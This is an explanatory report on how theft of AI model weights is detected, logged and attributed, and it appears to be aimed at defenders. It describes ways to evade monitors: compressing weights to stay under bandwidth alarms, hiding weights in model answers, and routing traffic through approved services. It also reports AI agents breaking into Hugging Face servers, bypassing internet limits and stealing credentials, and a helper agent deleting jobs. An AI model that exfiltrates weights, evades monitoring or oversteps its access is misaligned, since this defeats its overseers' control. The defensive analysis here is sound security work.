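# Detecting, Recording and Attributing the Theft or Unauthorised Transfer of AI Model Weights Across Borders

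## What model weights are and how they can leave their owner's hands

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy of those files and suitable software and hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and let customers use those models only over the internet. Exfiltration means copying weights out of the owner's systems without permission. Detecting it means noticing that a copy has left, recording it means keeping records that an outsider can check, and attributing it means finding out, with a stated degree of confidence, who took the copy and on whose behalf. All three are harder once the copy crosses a border, because the owner, the thief and the machine holding the file may fall under different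 governments.

### What is in the file

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a series of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by and the constants it adds. They start out close to random, and training repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the model predicts the training text better. Engineers also call them parameters and count them in billions.

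The size of the file follows from the number of parameters and the number of bits (binary digits) that store each one:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model of 70 billion parameters at 16 bits takes 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes (GB). That fits on a memory stick, and a line carrying one gigabit per second would move it in under 19 minutes. A trillion parameters at the same precision take 2 terabytes, which would need about four and a half hours. Engineers can also store each number in fewer bits, which shrinks the file with some loss of quality. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, said the largest models of the time were terabytes in size and that this helped defenders, because a large file is easier to watch.

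Owners usually have more than one copy to watch, though. A training run can last weeks and may crash, so engineers regularly save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints. A checkpoint meant for resuming the run holds more than the weights. With a common training method, it also holds two running averages for every parameter, and often a more precise copy of the parameter itself. At 32 bits each, those three numbers take 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model. A thief can discard the averages and keep the rest, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model.

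Once training ends, the weights go onto inference servers, which run the model to answer users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) explains that these servers are hard to protect because they have to hold the weights while the provider lets data flow in and out of the same data centre, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. RAND lists other places where weights need protection, including research systems, where staff modify trained models, and "on-premises" deployments, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines.

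The weights file is most of what a thief needs to run a model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens for running a model. The owner's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to a stolen copy because they operate on the owner's servers. In an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies, US senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks likened a theft of weights to the loss of a finished product rather than a blueprint (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

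### Five routes out

An outsider can break in and take model weights, an insider can steal them, someone who holds them lawfully can pass them on, someone can release them by accident, or an AI system can move them on its own. These routes differ in who moves the file and what that party had permission to do, which matters when someone has to trace the transfer and decide which law it broke.

An outside intruder has no right to be in the system and gets in through, for example, a stolen password or a software flaw. AI companies have suffered such break-ins, but the reported losses were of things other than weights. In early 2023 an intruder reached an internal forum at OpenAI and took details of how the company designs its technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The French developer Mistral suffered an intrusion in May 2026, after which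 about 450 code repositories, roughly 5 GB, went on sale. The stolen files were reportedly source code, and even if all 5 GB had been weights, they would have made up a small model of 2.5 billion parameters at 16 bits each. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that a seller claimed a second breach that September, which Mistral denied.

An insider already has an account and a reason to use it, so they don't need to break in. The access log shows an authorised person doing something they may do every day. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk but disagreed sharply about the remedy. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Senators Grassley and Banks asked each company how many people have privileged access, a question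 Axios highlighted in *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Their letter cites a former Google employee's conviction earlier that year for stealing proprietary information about the company's AI development, but the senators do not describe that information as weights.

In an onward transfer, a customer, research partner or cloud host lawfully receives the weights under conditions and then passes them to somebody else. The best-known leak happened this way. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later a link to the files appeared on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. In January 2024 a Mistral model also leaked online. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer that had early access.

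Weights can be released by accident when someone makes a storage folder public or uploads the wrong file. Strangers can then download them without breaking into anything. RAND lists faulty configuration and forgotten, less secure copies among the weaknesses that attackers exploit, so an accident can also help an intruder get in. Once a developer deliberately publishes its weights, RAND notes, guarding particular copies has no further value.

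An AI system could also copy weights, its own or another model's, without anyone having told it to. No such case is publicly known. The idea has seemed less strange since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions no theft of weights. Grassley and Banks had already asked the companies whether they would notify the government of a suspected theft by a foreign actor and, as a separate question, whether they would do so if a model tried to exfiltrate weights.

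Some cases will fit more than one heading. A foreign intelligence service may bribe an employee or get its own agent hired, so that an insider steals the weights on an outsider's orders. An investigator who labels the case "insider" too early may stop before finding out who ordered the theft.

Distillation differs from exfiltration in that no file of weights leaves the owner. A developer puts many questions to a rival's model, collects the answers and trains a new model on them. The new model has its own weights and imitates the original only as far as the answers allow, and its maker has to pay for a training run. Distillation can be legitimate. According to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, the US House committee on China objects to distillation through fraudulent accounts, proxy networks or breaches of a company's terms of service.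 Investigators look for a copied file in cases of exfiltration, but in cases of distillation they examine customer accounts and the questions sent from them.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND's 2024 study sorts the problem by technique. It lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that could help an attacker reach the weights and take them, in nine categories. These are:

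- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which covers bribery and extortion

The methods range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts and included a method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several reported uses that had never become public. RAND's 38 methods include distillation, because its scope covers "mimicry" of weights as well as theft, so the figure is not a count of theft methods alone.

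The same study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can likely stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access log; multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Logging of all sensitive interactions; weights kept only on servers |
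| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through copy-resistant software; automated anomaly detection |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output rate; monitoring logs protected in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent security layers |

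SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached only SL2. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be reached and expected that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's experts agreed closely on the two lowest levels but much less on the top two. Their opinions ranged from SL3 measures being enough to stop everyone to no system being able to seriously hinder the most capable states.

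The scale is now widely used. Rinberg and colleagues describe their method as a step from SL3 towards SL4. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors and its own five levels. It notes that such know-how can leak in a short conversation, whereas weights form a single digital artefact. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third level of the original scale, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the newspaper's reporting. Anthropic conceded that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats, and OpenAI pointed to its several layers of protection. If the two people are right, a determined intelligence service could probably obtain either company's weights.

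### What the public knows

Very little is known about actual thefts of model weights. In 2024 RAND counted at least one known case, "and arguably two", of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and cited the LLaMA and Mistral leaks. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for an account of their defences. Reuters reported the letter and noted that few cases of stolen weights are known (Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. The committee Democrats' news page showed no reply by 2 October, though two days is hardly long enough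 for that to mean much.

The number of known thefts may understate the real number. Both of RAND's cases became known because somebody put the files on the open internet. A state that stole weights and ran them secretly in its own data centre would give outsiders no such sign. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Thefts of models that a company has built but not announced may be even less likely to become known, since the public would not know the models existed. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) published questions on this point, including how hard it would be for China to take the weights of the most powerful undisclosed models.

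### Seven facts for a useful record

A record of lost weights has to establish who took what, how much of it, when, from where, to where, and without whose permission. Even for the famous LLaMA leak, public accounts answer only some of these questions. They establish what leaked, roughly when it appeared online, and that it became available to anyone, but not whose licensed copy it was.

Some of the seven are less simple than they sound. "What" means a particular checkpoint, since a company may hold dozens under one model's name. "How much" matters because part of a weights file will not usually run as a working model, although a thief who has taken half may return for the rest. "When" may be a period rather than a moment. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that are too fast for anyone to stop (for example, 10,000 servers each sending out a ten-thousandth of the file), leaks that last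 days or weeks, which a response team might interrupt, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value before the thief has the whole file. "Who" has to be a person or an organisation, but a log usually contains only an account name. Each of the two places can also have several answers, because a company in one country may keep its weights on a rented server in another.

Permission is the easiest of the seven to overlook. An intruder never had any. An employee may be allowed to use the weights but not to copy them, and a customer may be allowed to copy them onto its own machines but not to pass them on. Where the law requires an export licence, even an owner who sends its own weights abroad can lack the state's permission.

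## Detecting theft from access records and outbound traffic

To steal a weights file, a thief has to read it, usually decrypt it, and then move it somewhere else. Each step can leave a log entry, but engineers and their programs create many similar entries when they open, load and copy weights for legitimate work. Detection therefore depends on finding an entry that matches no known job, or several entries that look ordinary separately but make no sense together.

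### Five events to log

Stealing weights from storage starts with reading the file, which the storage system can log. A useful log entry gives the time, the account, the network address of the request, the checkpoint and the number of bytes read. It can reveal a stolen password if, for example, an account that has never opened a weights file reads a terabyte from an unfamiliar address. The log is much less useful against an intruder who has taken over an inference server, because that server already has the weights in memory and reading them from there creates no entry.

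Owners can encrypt the file and keep the decryption key in a separate system that logs who requested each release of the key, for which model, on which machine and with whose approval. Someone who has copied only the encrypted file still needs the key. One release can cover many reads, so the log is short enough for staff to check each entry against a list of approved jobs. But an ordinary inference server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so anyone who controls a server that has properly received the key can take the weights without requesting the key again.

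When a server loads a model, the log entry should record the machine, the account that started the job and the exact checkpoint. Engineers identify a checkpoint by its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Investigators can use these entries to find a copy running inside the company without permission, whether an employee or an AI system started it, but not a copy that the thief loads on hardware elsewhere.

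Copying to new storage is often the last step before a file leaves. The log entry for each copy needs to record the source, the destination, the owner of the destination account and the amount of data. These entries show both an insider copying weights to a private storage account and an intruder collecting pieces of the file in a forgotten folder. File names and sizes are unreliable because a thief can rename, compress or split the file. Copying to a memory stick may leave no trace unless the machine logs attached devices.

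Finally, network equipment can count the bytes that leave. Each log entry gives the sending machine, the destination address, the start and end times and the volume, but usually not the content, since most connections are encrypted. The log still shows the volume of a transfer when a thief uses a stolen administrator's password to make the read look legitimate. It does not record weights carried out of the building on a drive or copied within a cloud provider's network. Weights hidden in a model's ordinary answers are also hard to detect from this log. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), even a purpose-built test missed some weights sent this way at very low rates.

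### Why size helps the defender

A page of 500 English words takes about 3 kilobytes as plain text, so a 1 TB model is as much data as 330 million pages. A company can cap the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold weights, so that ordinary work gets through but a file of that size takes a long time to move. The cap slows a thief even if nobody is monitoring the traffic, and each extra day gives the owner more time to notice other signs of theft, such as a strange login.

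Anthropic described such a cap when it introduced stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for its Claude Opus 4 model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's limits on outbound bandwidth as "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected. Security systems can also block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual, as Anthropic explained in a shorter announcement. Setting the limits also improved the company's detection generally, because it had to work out how data was leaving its systems.

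The ASL-3 programme included more than 100 new controls, some of which produce the log entries described above. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic also collects security events in a central log with automated alerts, and sets out decoys that honest users have no reason to touch.

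### What Anthropic and OpenAI have added since

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls for weights, still including bandwidth limits and second-person approval. Others included cloud rules that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts, and refusal of sensitive requests from unapproved network locations even if the credentials are valid. According to an outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic listed the same ten in the August edition but blacked out caveats on six without saying which, so readers can't tell whether the bandwidth limit has a caveat. None of these accounts gives the limit in gigabytes per day either, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

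Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, sets a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development. Anthropic wants AI systems to search those records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. It also plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, though in May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

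In August 2026, the month after it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was strengthening the protection and encryption of weights for its more capable models (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Later that month, it said it was "further controlling access to model weights" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Neither statement explains who will keep access or what the company will log when they use it. OpenAI has been more specific about the research model that drove the break-in, which it deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers (OpenAI, 2026).

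According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is restricting outbound connections from its research systems to approved destinations, and it checks even those connections for signs of exfiltration and unusual volume. It is also setting a common minimum of monitoring across its research systems, covering accounts and permissions, network activity, and the administrative commands that change how machines are set up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company has reduced standing privileges, meaning access that an account keeps whether or not its owner currently needs it. With fewer standing privileges, fewer people can read weights without first making a request, which can be logged.

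### What compression does to the defender's advantage

A bandwidth cap helps less if the thief can compress the weights first. Companies already compress models by two to four times to run them cheaply, but their compressed models must still answer users quickly, whereas a thief can wait. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how small the file can get if the thief accepts slow decompression and some further training afterwards, which still costs far less than training a model from scratch.

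They used two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, whose names give their parameter counts in billions. They compressed each model to three sizes, restored each compressed version and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score (%) | Points lost |
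|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 | – |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 1.0 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 | – |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5 | 22.0 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, which made it about 14 times smaller (the paper rounds this to 16). Brown and colleagues gave the same further training to a model with random starting weights, and it scored no better than guessing, so the restored ability came from the compressed weights and not from the extra training. Models compressed with AQLM, an existing method that engineers use for running models, had already dropped to guessing level at that size.

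The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at roughly 10 times compression. But it received only a twentieth as much further training, so the two sets of results don't show whether bigger models are easier or harder to compress. At its two milder settings, the new method performed about as well as AQLM.

The paper's abstract gives a compression range of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", but the evidence for the upper end is weaker. Brown and colleagues suggest that Meta's Llama-3-70B might shrink by 160 times, though for that model they measured only how closely the restored weights matched the originals and did not check whether it could still answer questions. A defender should probably plan for 16 times, since a similar ratio worked on one real model, and treat 100 times as possible.

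To estimate the effect on theft, Brown and colleagues imagined an intruder on an inference server that holds a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 TB at 16 bits. The intruder hides the weights in answers to as many as 200,000 fake accounts, and up to a tenth of each answer carries stolen data. The time needed is then:

days = size of the thief's file ÷ (data sent per account per day × accounts × hidden share)

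If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the thief can move at most 0.6 GB a day. At that rate, the full file would take 6,000 days, and a file compressed 32 times would take 188. If each account also receives one image a day, the full file would take 118 days and the compressed file under 4. The paper reports the change for the compressed file as a drop from months to days. The assumed compression of 32 times is slightly stronger than the strongest setting tested, at which the small model had already lost 8 points.

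Brown and colleagues also assume that the owner has a 0.1% chance of catching the thief on any given day. The thief's chance of finishing is therefore 0.999 raised to the number of days the theft takes. For the text-only case, compression raises that chance from about 0.25% to 83%. The 0.1% is a guess, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of keeping it constant however fast the thief works. Sending data to 200,000 accounts should be easier to notice than sending it to 200. The estimate also leaves out the risk that compressing the file on the owner's servers could set off an alarm before any data left.

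The paper tests three defences that alter the weights themselves:

- Extra training can make weights harder to compress, but only by 3–10%, which is little help against a 14-fold saving.
- The owner can keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in 2023. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo it cheaply for one layer, though relearning the whole model at once was much harder.
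- A hidden mark in the weights can record the time and the server a copy came from. Brown and colleagues favour this option because it is cheap and survived ordinary further training. They did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it, and it helps to trace a stolen copy without making the theft any slower.

The paper also suggests separating the servers that hold a language model from those that produce images, speech or video, so that the servers with the language model's weights need only enough bandwidth for text. By its figures, sending out the uncompressed file would take 6,000 days with bandwidth for text alone, but 118 days with bandwidth for text and one image per account.

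### Setting the alarm for a 1 TB model

Take a 1 TB model, which at 16 bits has 500 billion parameters, and suppose that the thief can use the whole of a daily cap. At 16 times compression, only 62.5 GB has to leave. Suppose also that the security team needs two days from the alarm to cutting off the thief. The alarm must then sound before the amount already gone reaches this threshold:

threshold = size of the thief's file − (daily cap × response time in days)

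| Daily cap | Time to move 1 TB | Time at 16× compression | Threshold, uncompressed | Threshold, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 10 days | 15 hours | 800 GB | No threshold is early enough |
| 20 GB | 50 days | 3.1 days | 960 GB | 22.5 GB |
| 5 GB | 200 days | 12.5 days | 990 GB | 52.5 GB |

An owner with a cap of 20 GB a day who plans only for the uncompressed file might set the alarm at 900 GB. A thief who compresses the file first would send only 62.5 GB and never trigger it. With a cap of 100 GB a day and a two-day response, no alarm can stop the theft of the compressed file in time, so the owner has to lower the cap below about 31 GB a day or respond faster.

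If the team reacts faster and cuts the connection within 30 minutes, only about 2 GB leaves before then, even under the 100 GB cap, and the threshold can rise to 60 GB. OpenAI already has a similar rule for monitoring AI agents. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts.

The threshold has to apply to a running total over weeks, because a daily limit misses a thief who sends a little every day. But unexplained, innocent traffic also adds up, and at 1 GB a day it would trip a 22.5 GB threshold about every three weeks.

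An owner also can't rely on counting everything that leaves, because answers to customers leave over the same network. Rinberg and colleagues propose one way to separate that traffic, which is to require each message leaving an inference server to match an incoming request. This prevents a hijacked server from starting to send data on its own. A thief can still send requests from outside, so the researchers also recommend checking users' identities and inspecting the answers.

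### Insiders and routine copies

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have standing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The log entries of people with such access look normal.

A mismatch between entries in the access records may expose a thief who has approved access. If an engineer asks for access to test one checkpoint and then copies three, the copying log will not match the stated reason. Requiring a second person to approve access makes this comparison possible, but it depends on that person paying attention. Anthropic found that employees who approve commands from its coding agent had become less careful, probably because hardly any of the commands are malicious. People who approve access to weights could easily become less careful too.

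Routine copying can trigger false alarms. A training run that saves a checkpoint every two hours and sends each one to a backup site makes 84 large transfers a week, and an alarm based only on size would flag them all. The usual remedy is to list the expected copies, with the job, source and destination of each, and to raise an alarm for any copy not on the list. But a thief who takes over the backup job gets the same exemption, so the owner also has to log changes to the list and to the job's destination.

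Companies have published little about how many false alarms weight transfers trigger. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its coding agents, which was raising about 10,000 flags a week in February 2026. Software filtered and summarised the flags, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts. If alarms about weights came in at a similar rate, software would do most of the judging, and a careful insider would need to fool only the filter.

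Gaps in the log are a more serious problem than noise. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of its helper agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so an unlogged theft would cause no such damage. An intruder with administrator rights might also create gaps by deleting entries, so the log itself needs protection.

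### Approved accounts and services

Many companies keep weights on rented cloud servers, and a copy from one storage account to another at the same provider may never cross the owner's network boundary. When it doesn't, the owner's count of outbound bytes does not rise, even if the receiving account belongs to somebody else or is in another country. Only the provider's record would show the copy.

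Anthropic's rule against writing weights outside its perimeter deals with the simplest version of this theft, but it doesn't help if the thief controls an account inside the perimeter or can change the rule. The provider's own staff could also steal the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical forum post, argues that the company's promise to resist corporate espionage has to cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which host its models. Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval of access, but it would still depend on a partner's log to investigate that partner's employees.

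The Hugging Face incident shows how an approved service can be used to get around limits on internet access. OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service called Artifactory, which could download software packages from the internet. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to send their own requests to the internet. OpenAI describes the theft of credentials and data, not weights, but someone stealing weights could use the same kind of route.

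Detection was slow. An OpenAI team saw some of the forbidden internet access in late May, and the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what it meant. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service. Unusual requests involving account credentials triggered the alert that finally exposed them on 19 July, eleven days later. A thief would need less than a third of that time to move the compressed 1 TB model under a 20 GB cap.

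## Detecting weights hidden in a model's answers

An inference server has to send answers to customers, so an intruder who controls it could hide the model's weights in the wording of those answers and pass them to an accomplice posing as a customer. Hiding data in ordinary-looking content is called steganography. The main defence is inference verification, in which a trusted machine re-runs a sample of requests and checks that each answer is the one the model should have given.

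A simple filter for gibberish would stop an intruder from replacing answers with raw data, but a language model usually has several sensible next words to choose from, and an intruder can hide data in those choices. Someone who sees only the finished text can't tell whether the words were chosen at random or by an intruder. Inference verification fixes the random numbers in advance, so that the model's choice of each word is almost fully determined.

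### How a replay works

At each position in an answer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token partly at random. A common method adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total:

Y* = argmax (logit ÷ T + Gumbel noise)

"Argmax" means the token with the highest value. T is the temperature, a setting that makes answers more or less varied. Gumbel noise is a set of random numbers, one per token, drawn from a distribution that makes this method pick each token with the probability the model gives it. The generator that produces these numbers always gives the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the scores can therefore work out Y*, the prescribed token.

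Suppose T is 1 and the leading candidates are "large", "big" and "huge", with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3. If the seed gives noise of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.5, so the prescribed token is "big". An honest server using this seed should not send "large", even though that word would also fit and had the highest score before the noise was added.

The whole check has five steps:

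1. A trusted system commits to a seed for the request, which means recording it so that nobody can change it later.
2. The system that passes answers to customers logs the request, the answer, the seed and the versions of the model and software.
3. An isolated machine picks logged answers at random, in a way the inference server can't predict.
4. That machine runs each request and its answer through a clean copy of the model and computes Y* at every position.
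5. It counts the positions where the server sent a different token, and measures by how much that token lost to Y*.

In step 4, the machine always continues from the tokens that the server actually sent. Otherwise, a single different token could change every later token in the replay. Using the finished answer also lets the machine process all positions at once, with three to five times the throughput of generating the answer again, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

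Step 5 uses their scoring method, Token-DiFR (DiFR stands for "divergence from reference"). The score for each token is the total for Y* minus the total for the token sent, so it is 0 when the two tokens match and 0.3 if the server in the example sent "large". The method limits extreme scores and averages the rest over many tokens. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

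Using the seed makes the check much harder to fool. Karvonen and colleagues compared Token-DiFR with a simpler test that ignores the seed and measures only the words' average likelihood. They served a degraded copy of a model and adjusted its temperature until that average matched the original model's. The simpler test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

The owner can replay a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) used for verification would be enough for roughly every 200,000 GPUs serving customers. Recognising an altered answer in the sample is harder than drawing one, because unaltered answers also show mismatches when replayed.

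### Why honest servers produce mismatches

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different sums for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then it rounds 100.8 to 101.

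A GPU adds millions of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on the type of GPU, the software version and how many customers' requests the server is processing together (the batch size). A different order can slightly change the results, usually without affecting which token is chosen. But when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest total, the change can swap them, and the replay then gives a different token from the one an honest server sent.

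Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr measured how often this happens in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They replayed 250 honest answers, each up to 512 tokens long, from each of four open models:

| Model | Tokens that mismatch | Answers with at least one mismatch | Mean mismatches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
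| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

Separate measurements in *MarginGate* (2026) are similar. Across five open models, changing the batch size alone altered 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens.

The two models with the most mismatches are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A rounding difference might change which parts handle a token, and so have a larger effect on the scores. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since four models that differ in many other ways are too few to confirm it.

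Commercial services may be noisier than the systems in these tests. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the answers diverged. They diverged at about 5% of the points on the map, compared with 0.2% when the researchers repeated the experiment with a Llama model on their own machine.

Up to 87% of honest answers contained a mismatch, so an alarm triggered by every mismatch would be useless. The gap between the two leading tokens is more informative. When the gap was smallest, 10% to 40% of honest tokens mismatched, depending on the model, compared with fewer than 0.1% when it was widest. A mismatch across a wide gap is therefore much harder to explain by rounding.

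### A ceiling on the leak

Rinberg and colleagues asked how much data an adversary could send without failing the check, whatever method it used. They framed the question as a game in which a random string of bits stands in for the weights. The adversary's program on the server receives the string and the seed, and writes an answer. A "warden" examines the answer and can block it. If the answer passes, the adversary's partner outside has to reconstruct the whole string from it. A checking rule is secure if it rarely blocks honest answers and leaves the adversary with almost no better chance of reconstructing the string than guessing.

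In the game, the adversary controls the server and can send any request, and in the harshest version its partner outside also knows the seed. But it can't tamper with the verification machine, change the log, predict which answers the owner will check or send signals by other means, such as the timing of replies. It must also have no control over the random numbers, because an intruder who could choose the seeds could send information through that choice, and the replay would still match.

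The ceiling comes from counting the tokens that the check would accept at each position. If only one token is acceptable, the adversary has no choice and can convey nothing. With two acceptable tokens it can convey one bit, and with four, two bits. In general:

most bits that can leak = sum over all positions of log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

Without any check, a token from a vocabulary of 200,000 could carry up to 17.6 bits of hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues tested their check on two Llama and two Qwen models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reduced the limit to under 0.5% of that, or roughly 0.09 bits per token. If a provider sends 1 TB of text a day, as Rinberg and colleagues assume, at most 5 GB of it could then be stolen data. Stealing a 1 TB model would take at least 200 days instead of as little as one, though compressing the model first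 would shorten that.

The slowdown of over 200 times is measured against a thief who uses all 17.6 bits, whose answers would be gibberish that a much simpler filter could catch. The slowdown must be smaller when measured against a thief who writes fluent text. However, the 0.5% is an upper limit for a very well-informed adversary, and a real one would probably manage less.

Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, repeated the measurement on six models. With ordinary prompts, the slowdown was about 250 times for three of them but only 146 times for Qwen3-30B, the model used for the original headline figure. Hostile prompts, which the thief's accomplice can send as a customer, cut the slowdown to between 60 and 118 times, depending on the model. Kezins recommends adjusting the check's tolerance to how uncertain the model is at each position,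 instead of fixing it in advance from ordinary traffic.

Rinberg and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 0.01% in their abstract and about 0.01% in a summary of the work. Both rates are per token, so at 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a false positive.

The 0.01% false-positive rate also counts only tokens labelled "dangerous", the most serious of three labels. A token is "safe" if it is plausible given the seed. An implausible token is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top of the model's raw scores, before the noise is added, and "dangerous" if it ranks lower. The published results allow up to 0.5% of tokens to be suspicious without counting them as false positives. A security team that also investigated suspicious tokens could therefore have up to 50 times as many to check.

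### An alarm that can run for years

Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine the labels of many tokens into a single decision about whether to raise an alarm. The choice is difficult because the monitor has to run for as long as the service does. If the owner tests each day's answers with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is 63%. If the owner lowers the daily false-alarm rate to compensate, a patient thief can hide more data in the answers without being detected.

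Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues solve this with a running total of evidence that works like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with 1 unit and, before each answer, bets that it will contain a suspicious mismatch. If the server is honest, the odds are fair or slightly unfavourable to the gambler, so a gambler who keeps winning large amounts has good reason to think that the server isn't honest.

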